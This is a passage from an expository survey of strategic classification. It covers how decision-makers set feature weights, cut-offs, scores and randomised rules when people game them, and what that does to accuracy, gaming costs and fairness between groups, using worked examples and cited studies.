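Frankel and Kartik's decision-maker cares only about accuracy. That may be reasonable for a search engine, but a government deciding who gets a benefit should also care about what citizens spend on qualifying. Frankel and Kartik note that a decision-maker with this concern should reduce the weight further. The concern doesn't change the fixed point, because people have already spent the money by the time the decision-maker refits the rule.

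In the two-feature example, lowering the weight from 0.44 to 0.30 increases the loss by 14% and cuts gaming expenditure by more than half. Lowering it from 0.30 to 0 saves less expenditure than the first reduction and adds nearly seven times as much loss.

Suppose the decision-maker minimises the loss plus λ times gaming expenditure. The best weight on b then satisfies

4w³ + (1.5 + λ)w = 1.

If λ is 1, so that a unit of expenditure is as bad as a unit of squared error, the best weight is about 0.34. If λ is 10, it is about 0.09. The best weight never reaches zero because expenditure is proportional to the square of the weight, so a very small weight causes almost no gaming but still provides some information.

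The result depends on how gaming is measured. If the decision-maker objects to the average shift in the feature instead of its cost, each equal reduction in the weight brings the same benefit, and dropping b is best once λ reaches 1. This measure could apply where every false report does harm however little it costs to make, such as when researchers use the same records to study a disease.

The adjustment would be upward if gaming were partly useful. An employer who benefits from the extra work people do to look good might want a weight above the one best for accuracy, and perhaps even above the fixed point.

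### Dropping a feature altogether

Dropping a feature means giving it zero weight, and accuracy alone rarely justifies doing so. If the variance of gaming ability in the two-feature example rises from 1 to 10, the best weight on b falls from 0.44 to 0.25. The loss is then 0.336, still well below the 0.5 from dropping b. The error from gaming shrinks with the fourth power of the weight because people game a feature less when its weight is smaller.

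Agencies nevertheless drop some features because they are easy to game. In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses or more severe ones, so insurers have a reason to record as many as they can. *Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that this would cost the government an extra $40 billion in 2025. To limit the problem, the agency that runs the programme removed protein-calorie malnutrition and angina from its payment formula for 2024. It also gave diabetes with and without complications the same weight, so that insurers gain nothing by recording the more severe version.

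Kaur and colleagues find that ease of manipulation alone does not justify dropping a feature. A decision-maker who can set every weight separately never does better by dropping a feature, since they could already give it a weight of zero. Dropping one can help when the decision-maker has only cruder tools, as agencies often do. A common example is ridge regression, which shrinks all the weights using a single setting.

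If all the features in the formula are about equally easy to manipulate, the agency can keep them all and use one setting to shrink their weights. If one feature is much easier to manipulate than the rest, a setting strong enough for that feature shrinks the other weights too much. Dropping that feature may then be better, especially if one that is harder to manipulate contains most of the same information. Audits are another solution, because they can make the easy feature as hard to manipulate as the others.

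Kaur and colleagues tested this on Medicare payments with simulated manipulation. They found that excluding the ten groups of diagnoses that contributed most to the extra coding, as an earlier proposal suggested, was not the most accurate choice. A method that chose the features and the amount of shrinkage together would keep some of the ten. However, they assume that every insurer faces the same costs and that nobody adjusts the intercept after manipulation begins, so the harm in their model is a uniform overpayment. Adjusting the intercept would remove that harm, but not the kind Frankel and Kartik describe, where some people game more than others.

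### When agents have hard budgets

All these arguments for a smaller weight rely on people gaming less when the weight falls. Hard-budget agents don't, because they have no other use for their budget. If each unit of change to feature b costs 1, a person with budget B raises b by B whenever its weight is above zero. The loss becomes

(1 − w)²/2 + w²/4 + w² × (variance of budgets).

The last term now has the same form as the one before it, so gaming acts like extra noise in feature b. The amount of noise doesn't depend on the weight, so the data look the same whatever positive weight the decision-maker chooses, and the best fit to them is also the best rule to announce. With one gameable feature, the fixed point and the commitment optimum are the same, so commitment brings no gain.

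If budgets have a variance of 1, the best weight on b is 0.29 and the loss is 0.357. A decision-maker who starts with the naive weight reaches the best weight after one round of retraining. If everyone has the same budget, the last term disappears. The best weight is then the naive 0.67 and the loss is 0.167, the same as if nobody gamed, provided the decision-maker adjusts the intercept.

The frontier also changes, because any positive weight on feature b leads people to spend their whole budgets. The most accurate weight therefore dominates every other weight except zero. The decision-maker can use that weight, with a loss of 0.357, or drop the feature and end the gaming, with a loss of 0.5. Dropping a feature is now a viable option, and the compromise weights that worked for cost-benefit agents are inefficient.

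Zrnic and colleagues reach a related result for linear regression. They assume that everyone has the same budget B, that each feature has a variance of 1, and that the rule has no intercept, so the decision-maker can't subtract the shift. If B is at most 1, the decision-maker's loss is the same whether it moves before or after the people it scores.

If B is larger, both sides do better when the people move first. Suppose there is one feature, its true coefficient is 1 and everyone has a budget of 2. A decision-maker who moves first sets a weight of 1/(1 + 2²) = 0.2, and everyone shifts their feature by 2 and gains 0.4. If the people move first and expect the decision-maker to refit, they do better to shift by only 1, because the best fit is then 1/(1 + 1²) = 0.5 and they gain 0.5. Using the whole budget would make the feature so unreliable that its weight would fall to 0.2. People can hold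 back only if they act as a group, since each person alone would still gain by shifting further.

### When the lender sees only a score

A bank that can see an applicant's full credit file may be unable to commit to giving a feature less weight. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) shows that a third party can partly solve this problem by combining the features into one number and showing the bank only that number.

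In Ball's model, a person can distort several features, a scoring company sees the features, and a lender makes the decision. The company commits to a scoring formula, and the lender makes the best prediction it can from what it sees, without committing to a rule in advance. Ball has in mind companies such as FICO, whose credit score had about 90% of the American market when he was writing. As in Frankel and Kartik's model, people shift each feature in proportion to its weight and to their gaming ability, but in Ball's that ability can differ between features.

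Ball compares three arrangements. If the lender sees all the features, the result is the retraining fixed point. If the lender can commit to its own rule, the result is the commitment optimum. Scoring falls between them. Applying Ball's conditions to the two-feature example gives these results:

| Arrangement | Weight on a | Weight on b | Loss | Gaming expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender sees both features | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
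| Lender sees only a score | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.245 | 0.103 |
| Lender commits to a rule | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.243 | 0.097 |

The score achieves almost three-quarters of the accuracy improvement that full commitment would. It works because the lender sees only the combined effect of the two features and so can't reweight them. Given how people respond to the score, a lender who could see both features would want weights of 0.24 on feature a and 0.52 on feature b, which is less on a and more on b than the score gives. People would anticipate this change and game feature b more, so the extra information would not help the lender as it normally would.

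If the company reduces the weight on b, it must also give extra weight to a. The lender is free to reinterpret the score, so the score must be right on average, meaning that people who score one point higher are one point better on average. If the company lowered b's weight to 0.45 and left a's at 0.25, true quality would vary about 9% more than the scores suggested. The lender would stretch the scores to compensate, which would push b's weight back up to about 0.49. When the best score differs from what the lender would do with full information, it must underweight at least one feature and overweight at least one other.

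If the errors in different features are uncorrelated, Ball can identify which features are most underweighted compared with what would be best once people have responded. They are the features with the lowest ratio of the cubed standard deviation of natural noise to the standard deviation of gaming ability. These tend to be precise features on which people differ widely in their ability to game, and they may still have large weights in absolute terms. If two features are equally open to gaming, the more precise one gets the larger weight but is also more underweighted.

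If the ratio is the same for every feature, the best score is no more accurate than full disclosure. The same is true if there is only one feature, because the lender can work out its value from the score. For almost any other combination of features, the best score is more accurate than full disclosure.

In this example, people also spend less on gaming under a score than under full disclosure, and they spend least when the lender can commit. Since the average decision is the same in all three cases, the average person is better off with a committed lender than with a score. People who are best at gaming may prefer the score, because it rewards their ability more.

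Ball assumes a single scoring company and leaves open whether the gains would survive competition. If a rival sold lenders the underlying features, or a score with more weight on b, lenders could predict better as long as people kept responding to the old score.

### What linear rules leave out

Frankel and Kartik, like Ball, consider only linear rules, in which an extra point on a feature is always worth the same amount. In their results, "commitment optimum" therefore means the best linear rule. Frankel and Kartik say that nonlinear rules can typically do better, but they defend linear ones as simple, widely used, and easier for a decision-maker to commit to and for others to check.

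Restricting the decision-maker to linear rules matters less for the fixed point than for the commitment optimum. If the characteristics follow a normal distribution, or one of a broader family with similar symmetry, the best prediction from the data is also linear when people respond to a linear rule. A linear fixed point then remains a fixed point even if the decision-maker can choose any rule, but no similar result holds for the commitment optimum.

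Ball constructs a nonlinear rule that is more accurate than any linear rule when people's gaming ability varies enough. The lender names two exact values of a single feature. People who present the higher value get a good decision, those who present the lower one get a worse decision, and anyone else gets a terrible one, so everyone moves to one of the two values. Ball sets the values so that people with high natural levels of the feature mostly choose the higher one, which makes their choice informative even when gaming ability varies a great deal.

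He considers the rule unrealistic because people would have to control the feature exactly, the lender would have to measure it without error, and nobody could refuse to take part. The two values may also be far from anyone's natural level, so people could have to spend heavily to avoid the terrible decision. The rule would be accurate but lead to very high gaming expenditure.

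## When budgets are unequal or unknown

If everyone in the one-score example has a budget of 0.2, the decision-maker can raise the cut-off to 0.7 and lose no accuracy. If budgets differ, no single cut-off is right for everyone. Differences between people reduce accuracy here, as they do with the feature weights in Frankel and Kartik's model.

Suppose budgets vary but are unrelated to scores. Under a cut-off t, a person with budget B gets in if their original score is at least t − B, so accuracy among people with that budget is 0.5 + (t − B) − (t − B)². Averaging over the population gives

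accuracy after gaming = 0.5 + (t − m) − (t − m)² − v,

where m is the mean budget and v is the variance of budgets. The best cut-off is 0.5 + m, and the best attainable accuracy is 0.75 − v. The mean determines where to put the cut-off but has no effect on how accurate the rule can be. This holds as long as the best cut-off is no higher than 1 and nobody's budget exceeds it.

| Budgets | Variance | Best cut-off | Accuracy after gaming |
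|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Everyone 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 | 75% |
| Half 0, half 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 74% |
| Half 0.2, half 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 74% |
| Half 0, half 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 71% |

Doubling the gap between the two halves' budgets quadruples the loss. Even when the loss is small, the two halves can fare very differently. Here is the case where half the people have no budget, half have a budget of 0.2, and the cut-off is 0.6.

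| | No budget | Budget of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest original score that gets in | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of qualified people the rule rejects | 36% | 16% |
| Share of unqualified people the rule accepts | 16% | 36% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |

Without gaming, a cut-off of 0.5 would make all four of these error rates 25%. With gaming, the rule rejects a probably qualified person at 0.55 who has no budget and accepts a probably unqualified person at 0.45 who has one. A decision-maker who could see budgets could restore accuracy to 75% by using a cut-off of 0.5 for people without a budget and 0.7 for everyone else.

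### Who bears the errors

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, show that this pattern is general. In their model, any given change in features costs a high-cost group at least as much as a low-cost group. Acceptance is worth 1 to everyone, so higher costs work like a smaller budget. Their main example is the SAT, an American college admissions test for which some families can afford preparation courses and repeat attempts. They assume the decision-maker must use one rule for all groups, since separate rules are rarely possible in practice, especially when the groups are legally protected.

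A person's original score determines whether they are qualified, unlike in the one-score example, so each group has a cut-off that would sort its members perfectly. It is the highest score that someone who is only just qualified would be willing to reach. This cut-off is never higher for the high-cost group than for the low-cost group. Choosing a cut-off outside the range between the two adds errors without preventing any, so a decision-maker will choose one inside it, however much they mind each kind of error. Any unqualified people who are accepted will then be in the low-cost group, and any qualified people who are rejected will be in the high-cost group. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for several features with per-unit costs.

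The best cut-off within the range depends on how the cost of each extra point changes. Suppose the groups are the same size, scores are evenly spread, the groups' costs are proportional and both kinds of error are equally bad. If each extra point costs less than the one before, the best cut-off is the one that is perfect for the high-cost group. If each extra point costs more than the one before, the best is the one that is perfect for the low-cost group. If every point costs the same, all the cut-offs in the range are equally good. The one-score example also has constant costs, but its best cut-off is halfway between the two groups' ideal cut-offs. This is because misjudging people with a near-even chance of being qualified loses little accuracy, so it is better to be slightly wrong about both groups than very wrong about one.

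When the groups differ in size, the most accurate cut-off favours the larger one. Suppose 80% of people in the one-score example have a budget of 0.2 and the rest have none. The most accurate cut-off is then 0.66, with accuracy of 74.8% for the majority and 72.4% for the minority. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) proposes minimising the highest group error rate, and gives an efficient algorithm for separable costs and a small number of groups. In this example, that criterion would lower the cut-off to 0.6, giving both groups 74% accuracy and reducing overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But as the table above shows, two groups can have equal error rates even if one group's errors are mostly wrongful rejections and the other's are mostly wrongful acceptances.

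### Subsidies that leave everyone worse off

Hu and colleagues prove that if the decision-maker tries to help the high-cost group by paying part of its costs, some people in both groups can end up worse off and only the decision-maker better off. In their example, the groups are the same size and scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1. People are qualified from a score of 0.4 in the low-cost group and 0.3 in the high-cost group. Moving from a score of x to x′ costs the high-cost group 12√x′ − 12√x, and the same move costs the low-cost group between a sixth and a third less.

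Without a subsidy, the decision-maker sets the cut-off at 0.398. This sorts the high-cost group perfectly but lets in unqualified people from the low-cost group who start at 0.272 or above. If the decision-maker can offer a subsidy, it does best by paying 44% of the high-cost group's costs and raising the cut-off to 0.546. This sorts the low-cost group perfectly but shuts out qualified people from the high-cost group who start between 0.3 and 0.348. The overall error rate falls from 6.4% to 2.4%.

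The higher cut-off raises the high-cost group's costs by more than the subsidy lowers them. Someone in that group who starts at 0.35 would pay 0.47 to be accepted without the subsidy and 0.99 with it. Someone who starts at 0.45 would be accepted at no cost without the subsidy, but would have to pay 0.46 with it. The low-cost group faces the higher cut-off and gets no subsidy.

Hu and colleagues found similar cases with linear costs and a decision-maker who considers wrongful rejections twice as bad as wrongful acceptances. They also show that all three parties can prefer that nobody be able to game. These results prove that such cases exist, but not that they are typical. In the one-score example, half the people have a budget of 0 and half have a budget of 0.2. If the decision-maker gives everyone without a budget 0.2 to spend on raising their score, the best cut-off rises to 0.7 and accuracy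 rises to 75%. Recipients are now accepted if their original score is at least 0.5, instead of 0.6, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 have to use the subsidy to be accepted, when previously they didn't need to raise their scores. To avoid harm, Hu and colleagues suggest offering the subsidy and continuing to classify people as before.

### The gap in social burden

Even if a rule makes the same errors in two groups, qualified people in one group may need more money or effort to be accepted. Milli and colleagues call the difference in this social burden between the two groups the social gap, and prove that it tends to widen as the cut-off rises.

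Suppose first that qualified people in both groups have the same features, but every change costs the disadvantaged group κ times as much. Then

social gap = (κ − 1) × the advantaged group's social burden.

The gap never shrinks as the cut-off rises, because burden never falls. In the one-score example, if each unit of distance costs one group twice as much as it costs the other, the gap is 0.042 at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.114 at 0.7.

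A gap also appears when costs are the same but qualified people in one group tend to look less qualified. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers. With linear costs, raising the cut-off by one point adds the same amount to the burden of every qualified person below it, so the gap widens because a larger share of the disadvantaged group's qualified people are below it. Their theorem covers a broader family of costs, but it requires the disadvantaged group to have the larger share of its qualified people below every possible cut-off.

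Milli and colleagues checked this condition on 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Among borrowers who repaid, black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and this held across the whole scale. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for their best rates, and raising that cut-off would widen the social gap.

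The data don't include the cost of raising a credit score. Milli and colleagues assumed that every point costs the same, tried several values for that cost, and then tried a higher cost per point for black borrowers. The gap in burden between groups grew with the cut-off in every case, but this follows from the score distributions and the assumed costs. The study supports the direction of the effect but can't show its size. The direction also depends on the measure. If the measure is average net benefit instead of burden, the disadvantaged group still does no better than the other, but the gap doesn't always widen as the cut-off rises.

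The social gap also does not capture every kind of inequality. In the example where half the people have no budget, qualified people in both halves have to move equally far, so the gap is zero at every cut-off. But a cut-off of 0.6 rejects more than twice as many qualified people in the half without a budget as in the other half.

### When a fair rule becomes less fair

Many methods for making classifiers fair give up some accuracy to bring two groups' acceptance rates closer together. Estornell and colleagues found that gaming can make such a classifier less fair than an ordinary one, even if everyone has the same budget. Both kinds of classifier are chosen using data from before anyone games, and neither can use group membership in its decisions.

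This can happen when the one-score population consists of two equal groups, one with scores skewed towards the top (density 2x) and the other towards the bottom (density 2 − 2x). Scores across the whole population are still spread evenly. With a cut-off of t and no gaming, the groups' acceptance rates differ by 2t(1 − t). This difference peaks at t = 0.5, where the rule accepts 75% of one group and 25% of the other. An ordinary rule uses that cut-off because it is the most accurate. If a fair rule uses 0.7, the difference narrows to 42 percentage points.

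| Shared budget | Difference in acceptance, ordinary rule | Difference in acceptance, fair rule | Accuracy, ordinary rule | Accuracy, fair rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 points | 42 points | 75% | 71% |
| 0.1 | 48 points | 48 points | 74% | 74% |
| 0.2 | 42 points | 50 points | 71% | 75% |
| 0.3 | 32 points | 48 points | 66% | 74% |

The fair rule narrows the difference by excluding people scoring between 0.5 and 0.7, most of whom belong to the advantaged group. They are also closest to the new cut-off, so they are the first to game their way back in. For any budget between 0.1 and 0.7, the fair rule is less fair than the ordinary one. For any budget above 0.1, the fair rule is also more accurate. Estornell and colleagues prove that a similar reversal in accuracy occurs when the score perfectly separates qualified from unqualified people and the budget is large enough.

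Their main theorem covers single-score rules where the difference between the groups has one peak, as it does here. Some range of budgets makes the fair rule less fair if and only if the fair rule has the higher cut-off. A fair rule that lowered the cut-off to 0.3 would not have this problem. Fair rules tend to raise the cut-off when the advantaged group is overrepresented just above the ordinary cut-off.

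Estornell and colleagues tested this by simulating gaming on data about reoffending, American bar exam results and community crime rates, with groups defined by race. When the rules used one feature at a time, the fair rule had the higher cut-off in every case except one, which had hardly any unfairness to correct. When the rules used many features, reversals were common in the bar exam and community crime data but infrequent in the reoffending data, where the most predictive features were less closely related to race.

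*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* reports a similar failure in simulations where people could either game or improve. A firm that tried to equalise acceptance rates without considering how people would respond accepted nearly every unqualified person in most groups, but only about 30% of those in one group. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) attributes the reversal to advantaged people exploiting a published fairness constraint. In Estornell and colleagues' model, however, people need to know only the cut-off.

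The reversal is a danger for decision-makers who don't plan for gaming. In the example, a decision-maker who knew that everyone had a budget of 0.2 could raise the fair cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 and restore both the 42-point difference and the original 71% accuracy.

### Misjudging costs

Planning for gaming requires knowing how far people can move. In the one-score example, small mistakes about this reduce accuracy only slightly. If everyone has the same budget and the decision-maker misjudges it by e, the cut-off is off by e and accuracy is 0.75 − e². A mistake of 0.05 lowers accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point.

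Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that small mistakes about the cost function can greatly reduce accuracy for some populations. For any two cost functions in the family they study that assign different costs to changing the features, they construct a population for which a perfect linear rule exists under either one, but every rule that is perfect under one does badly under the other.

A version with a single score shows how the construction works. Suppose 10% of people are qualified and all score 0.51, while everyone else is unqualified and scores 0.49. If people can move 0.20, a cut-off of 0.70 is perfect, because qualified people can reach 0.71 and unqualified people only 0.69. If people can move 0.25, a cut-off of 0.75 is perfect for the same reason. Now suppose the decision-maker guesses wrong:

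- If the cut-off is 0.70 and people can move 0.25, everyone gets in and the rule is wrong about 90% of people.
- If the cut-off is 0.75 and people can move 0.20, nobody gets in and the rule is wrong about 10% of people, including everyone who is qualified.

With several features, the proof puts qualified people on one plane and unqualified people on a parallel plane. Only one set of relative weights separates the planes, so the decision-maker can choose only the cut-off. The gap between the planes is smaller than the difference in how far people can raise their scores under the two cost functions.

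The second mistake above comes from assuming that gaming is easy and setting a high cut-off as a precaution. Qualified people whom the rule would otherwise reject can correct its error by changing their features, but a cut-off that is too high stops them.

The construction is extreme because everyone is close to the boundary. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also study a more ordinary case, in which qualified and unqualified people form two bell-shaped clusters of equal size. If the centres of the clusters are four standard deviations apart, a decision-maker who knows how far people can move can be right 97.7% of the time. By their formula, misjudging how far people can move by a tenth of a standard deviation lowers accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. An error of one standard deviation lowers it by 5.7 points, and an error of two lowers it by 22.7 points.

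Large mistakes of this kind are easy to make when a feature costs little to change, because the distance people can move is their budget divided by the cost per unit. If a unit of change costs 0.05 and the decision-maker thinks it costs 0.10, people can move 20 units per unit of budget instead of the expected 10. For a feature that costs 1 per unit, the same error of 0.05 changes the distance by only about 5%. Errors also add up across features. In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's numerical examples, the loss of accuracy grew quickly towards 50 points as the number of features increased.

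### Preparing for the worst plausible cost

In Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's remedy, the decision-maker lists all the costs they consider plausible and chooses the minimax rule, the one whose worst performance across that list is best. The remedy is for cases where the decision-maker can't learn by trial and error, such as financial regulation.

Finding the rule is difficult because a tiny change in the weights can make many people move at once. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld therefore replace the error rate with a smoother penalty that is never smaller than the error rate. For any given rule, costs affect this penalty only through the largest score gain they allow, so the algorithm can find the worst plausible cost by searching over a single number instead of over the cost of every feature. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty under that cost, and repeats.

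They also add a term that penalises the largest possible score gain. This discourages large weights on features that may be cheap to change. It also makes the problem convex, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. A standard penalty on the size of the weights would have to be much stronger to do this if any feature were very cheap to change.

The algorithm provably approaches the best worst-case value of the combined penalty, but the resulting rule may not have the best worst-case accuracy. The guarantee fails if the true cost isn't on the list, but lengthening the list generally makes the rule more cautious. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how much this caution would reduce accuracy on real data.

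### Costs that depend on the rule

A rule can change what gaming costs. When American colleges made standardised tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities instead. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* models a university that admits students in two successive years. The university knows the first-year costs, but the possible second-year costs depend on the weights it uses in the first year. It chooses its first-year rule to minimise its loss over both years, assuming the worst possible second-year costs. It can choose a new rule once it learns the actual second-year costs.

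The paper tests this on 10,000 simulated applicants, using real statistics on SAT scores and extracurricular activities. It compares a university that accounts for the effect on later costs with one that ignores it. The table gives average numbers per 100 applicants each year, and the totals add the two years.

| | Accounts for later costs | Ignores later costs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors, first year | 26.8 | 25.9 |
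| Errors, second year | 7.4 | 23.7 |
| Total errors | 34.2 | 49.7 |
| Total applicants who game | 39.5 | 52.2 |
| Unqualified applicants who game | 15.7 | 41.1 |
| Qualified applicants who game | 23.7 | 11.0 |

The university that plans ahead makes slightly more errors in the first year and far fewer in the second, because its first-year rule makes gaming more expensive for the next applicants. Fewer applicants game overall, but more than twice as many qualified applicants do. The paper doesn't report social burden, which could rise when changes become more expensive.

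These results depend heavily on the assumption about how weights affect later costs. In the experiment, putting more weight on a feature allows it to become cheaper to game the following year. In the paper's example of optional tests, however, test preparation became cheaper when colleges gave the tests less weight. The experiment therefore shows that planning ahead can help a decision-maker who understands this relationship, but it doesn't show which way a real university should change its weights.

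The calculation is also hard. In a separate comparison, exhaustive search took nearly five hours to find the best solution. The paper's fast method took about 12 seconds, but its loss was on average 24.5% higher than the best solution's.

### A frontier for each budget

When the decision-maker doesn't know people's budget, each possible budget has its own efficient frontier. The table shows accuracy after gaming in the one-score example if everyone's budget is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Social burden doesn't depend on the budget, so it is the same in all three cases.

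| Cut-off | Social burden | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | 74% | 71% | 66% | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.072 | 75% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.7 | 0.114 | 74% | 75% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.8 | 0.171 | 71% | 74% | 75% | 71% |

Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.6 are efficient whatever the budget is. A cut-off of 0.7 is efficient if the budget is 0.2 or 0.3, but 0.6 dominates it if the budget is 0.1. A decision-maker who doesn't know the budget can't say whether 0.7 is efficient without deciding how to combine the three cases.

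One way to handle an unknown budget is to give each possible budget a probability and average the accuracies. Expected accuracy then follows the same formula as when budgets differ between people. It peaks when the cut-off is 0.5 plus the expected budget, where it equals 0.75 minus the variance of the budget. If the budget has an 80% chance of being 0.1 and a 20% chance of being 0.3, the peak is at a cut-off of 0.64, where expected accuracy is 74.4%. If the budget turns out to be 0.3, accuracy at that cut-off is only 72.4%.

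The other way is to choose the cut-off with the highest worst-case accuracy. That cut-off is 0.7, halfway between the best cut-offs for the smallest and largest budgets, and its accuracy is at least 74%. This approach doesn't require probabilities, but including an unlikely budget can change the result considerably. If the decision-maker also allows for a budget of 0.5, the chosen cut-off rises to 0.8. If the budget is in fact 0.1, accuracy will then be 71% instead of the 75% available at 0.6, and the social burden will be more than twice as high. Better information about costs would narrow the range, which is one reason Björkegren and colleagues measured them in Kenya.

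## Rules that are randomised or not fully disclosed

With a sharp cut-off, a tiny difference in score can decide whether someone is accepted, so people just below it have a strong reason to game. A decision-maker can weaken that reason by making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score. The decision-maker can also keep a sharp rule but not fully disclose it.

### A gradual chance of acceptance

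Suppose that people in the one-score example are cost-benefit agents who value acceptance at 0.2, the cost of moving 0.2. The decision-maker rejects everyone below 0.4, accepts everyone above 0.6, and holds a lottery for people in between, whose chance of acceptance is

p(x) = (x − 0.4)/0.2.

Raising a score by 0.1 on this ramp costs 0.1 and adds 50 percentage points to the chance of acceptance. Half of 0.2 is 0.1, so the move gains nothing. The same is true of every other move along the ramp, and someone who starts below 0.4 has to pay to reach the ramp before their chances improve at all. Nobody moves, and accuracy is

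1/2 + ∫₀¹ p(x)(2x − 1) dx = 0.75 − 0.2²/12 ≈ 0.747.

The loss is small because the lottery applies only to people who have a nearly even chance of being qualified.

| Rule | Agents | Accuracy after gaming | Share who move | Gaming expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cut-off at 0.7 | Either kind | 75% | 20% | 0.02 |
| Ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 | Cost-benefit | 74.7% | 0% | 0 |
| Ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 | Hard-budget | 70.7% | 40% | 0.06 |
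| Ramp from 0.6 to 0.8 | Hard-budget | 74.7% | 40% | 0.06 |

With cost-benefit agents, both the sharp cut-off and the first ramp are efficient. The ramp ends all spending and lowers accuracy by a third of a percentage point, far less than treating everyone alike would.

Agents with a hard budget will spend their whole 0.2 on any improvement in their chances. The decision-maker can restore accuracy by moving the ramp up to between 0.6 and 0.8, but people who start between 0.4 and 0.6 then spend 0.2 each, and people who start between 0.6 and 0.8 spend just enough to reach 0.8. Expenditure is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06, three times as much as with the sharp cut-off, so the cut-off dominates the ramp. As with feature weights, flattening the rule discourages only people who have another use for their money.

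The slope also has to be gentle enough to deter people from moving up the ramp. If people value acceptance at 0.25 instead of 0.2, every step up the first ramp is worth taking, and anyone who moves goes all the way to the top. The ramp then works like a sharp cut-off at 0.6, with accuracy of 72.8% and expenditure of 0.031. A ramp of width W centred on 0.5 deters everyone who values acceptance at W or less, and its accuracy is 0.75 − W²/12. Widening the ramp to 0.3 as a precaution would reduce accuracy to 74.25%.

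### When a lottery improves accuracy

A lottery can be more accurate than the best sharp cut-off only if that cut-off is less accurate than the score allows. A cut-off of 0.7 already reaches that limit, so a lottery can't improve on its accuracy. With a shared budget of 0.8, for example, there is room for improvement, because the best cut-off is 1, the top of the scale, with 66% accuracy and expenditure of 0.32. If people are cost-benefit agents, a ramp from 0.1 to 0.9 has 69.7% accuracy and no expenditure.

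Unequal budgets can have the same effect. When half the people have no budget and half have 0.2, the best cut-off is right 74% of the time, but it rejects 36% of qualified people in one half and 16% in the other. The ramp from 0.4 to 0.6 is right 74.7% of the time. Since nobody moves, it makes the same errors in both halves, rejecting about 25% of qualified people in each. The ramp is less accurate than the best cut-off if the two budgets are 0.2 and 0.4, because it then has to be 0.4 wide and is right 73.7% of the time, compared with 74%.

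Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which the decision-maker can't deter faking by raising the threshold, because the feature has only two values. Half the people have each value, and only those with the higher one are qualified. Faking the higher value costs half of what acceptance is worth. Every rule without a lottery is right half the time, because unqualified people fake the higher value if that gets them accepted. If the decision-maker accepts everyone with the higher value and a random half of those with the lower one, nobody gains by faking and accuracy is 75%.

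### The most efficient rule

Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus what qualified people spend on gaming, in units where acceptance is worth 1. They prove that a rule that gives nobody a reason to move can always achieve the highest possible efficiency. The theorem assumes that there is a single feature, that moving to a less qualified position is free, and that a direct move never costs more than the same move made in stages.

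The proof turns any rule into one that nobody games. If people leave their features unchanged, the new rule gives them the chance of acceptance they would get by gaming the old rule as profitably as possible, minus the cost of that gaming. Qualified people lose no more in their chance of acceptance than they save in spending, and unqualified people are no more likely to be accepted than before, so efficiency can't fall.

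In the one-score example, the ramp has an efficiency of 0.747, compared with 0.696 for the most efficient sharp cut-off, which is at 0.65. The theorem fails if a unit of spending counts for less than a unit of accuracy. In this example, a decision-maker who gave spending a weight below about 0.06 would prefer the sharp cut-off at 0.7.

When gaming is easier, the rule needs a gentler slope, which makes it less efficient. Braverman and Garg infer that a group that finds gaming harder can be classified well more easily, provided it has its own rule. Milli and colleagues, who assumed that everyone faced the same rule, found that such groups were at a disadvantage.

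### Choosing between linear rules at random

With several features, a decision-maker can draw one of several linear rules at random. Sundaram and colleagues give an example in which such a lottery always classifies everyone correctly, although no single linear rule can. A qualified person's features lie on a line between those of two unqualified people, so any straight boundary that accepts the middle person also accepts at least one of the others. The decision-maker tosses a coin to choose between two boundaries tilted in opposite directions, and people have to change their features before the toss.

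Acceptance is worth about 1.41 to each person. The middle person moves to a point that both rules accept, at a cost of 1.40. For each of the other two, an even chance of acceptance is worth only 0.71 but would cost at least 1.03, and certain acceptance would cost at least 1.73, so they stay where they are and both rules reject them.

Unlike the ramp, this lottery improves accuracy by getting a qualified person to game. The best single rule wrongly rejects that person, and nobody games. Under the lottery, the person is accepted but spends almost as much as acceptance is worth.

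Sundaram and colleagues also consider people who can move freely within a fixed region but can't leave it, which is much like having a hard budget. They prove that if a lottery over rules always classifies such people correctly, so does each rule in it. An unqualified person looks for the point with the best chance of acceptance. For the lottery to be always right, that chance must be zero, so none of the rules accepts any point within reach. A qualified person must be able to reach a point that every rule accepts, and could go there whichever rule was in force.

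A lottery can help against hard-budget agents if no single rule is perfect. In another example from Sundaram and colleagues, four people who can't move stand at the corners of a square, and only the top two are qualified. A fifth person, who is unqualified, starts in the centre and can move to places on either side of the square. Any line that separates the top corners from the bottom ones leaves the fifth person a way in, so any rule used alone gets at least one in five people wrong. If the lottery chooses between two lines tilted in opposite directions, the fifth person can satisfy either rule but not both, and the error rate falls to 10%. The sharp cut-off's advantage over the ramp for hard-budget agents therefore doesn't extend to every problem with several features.

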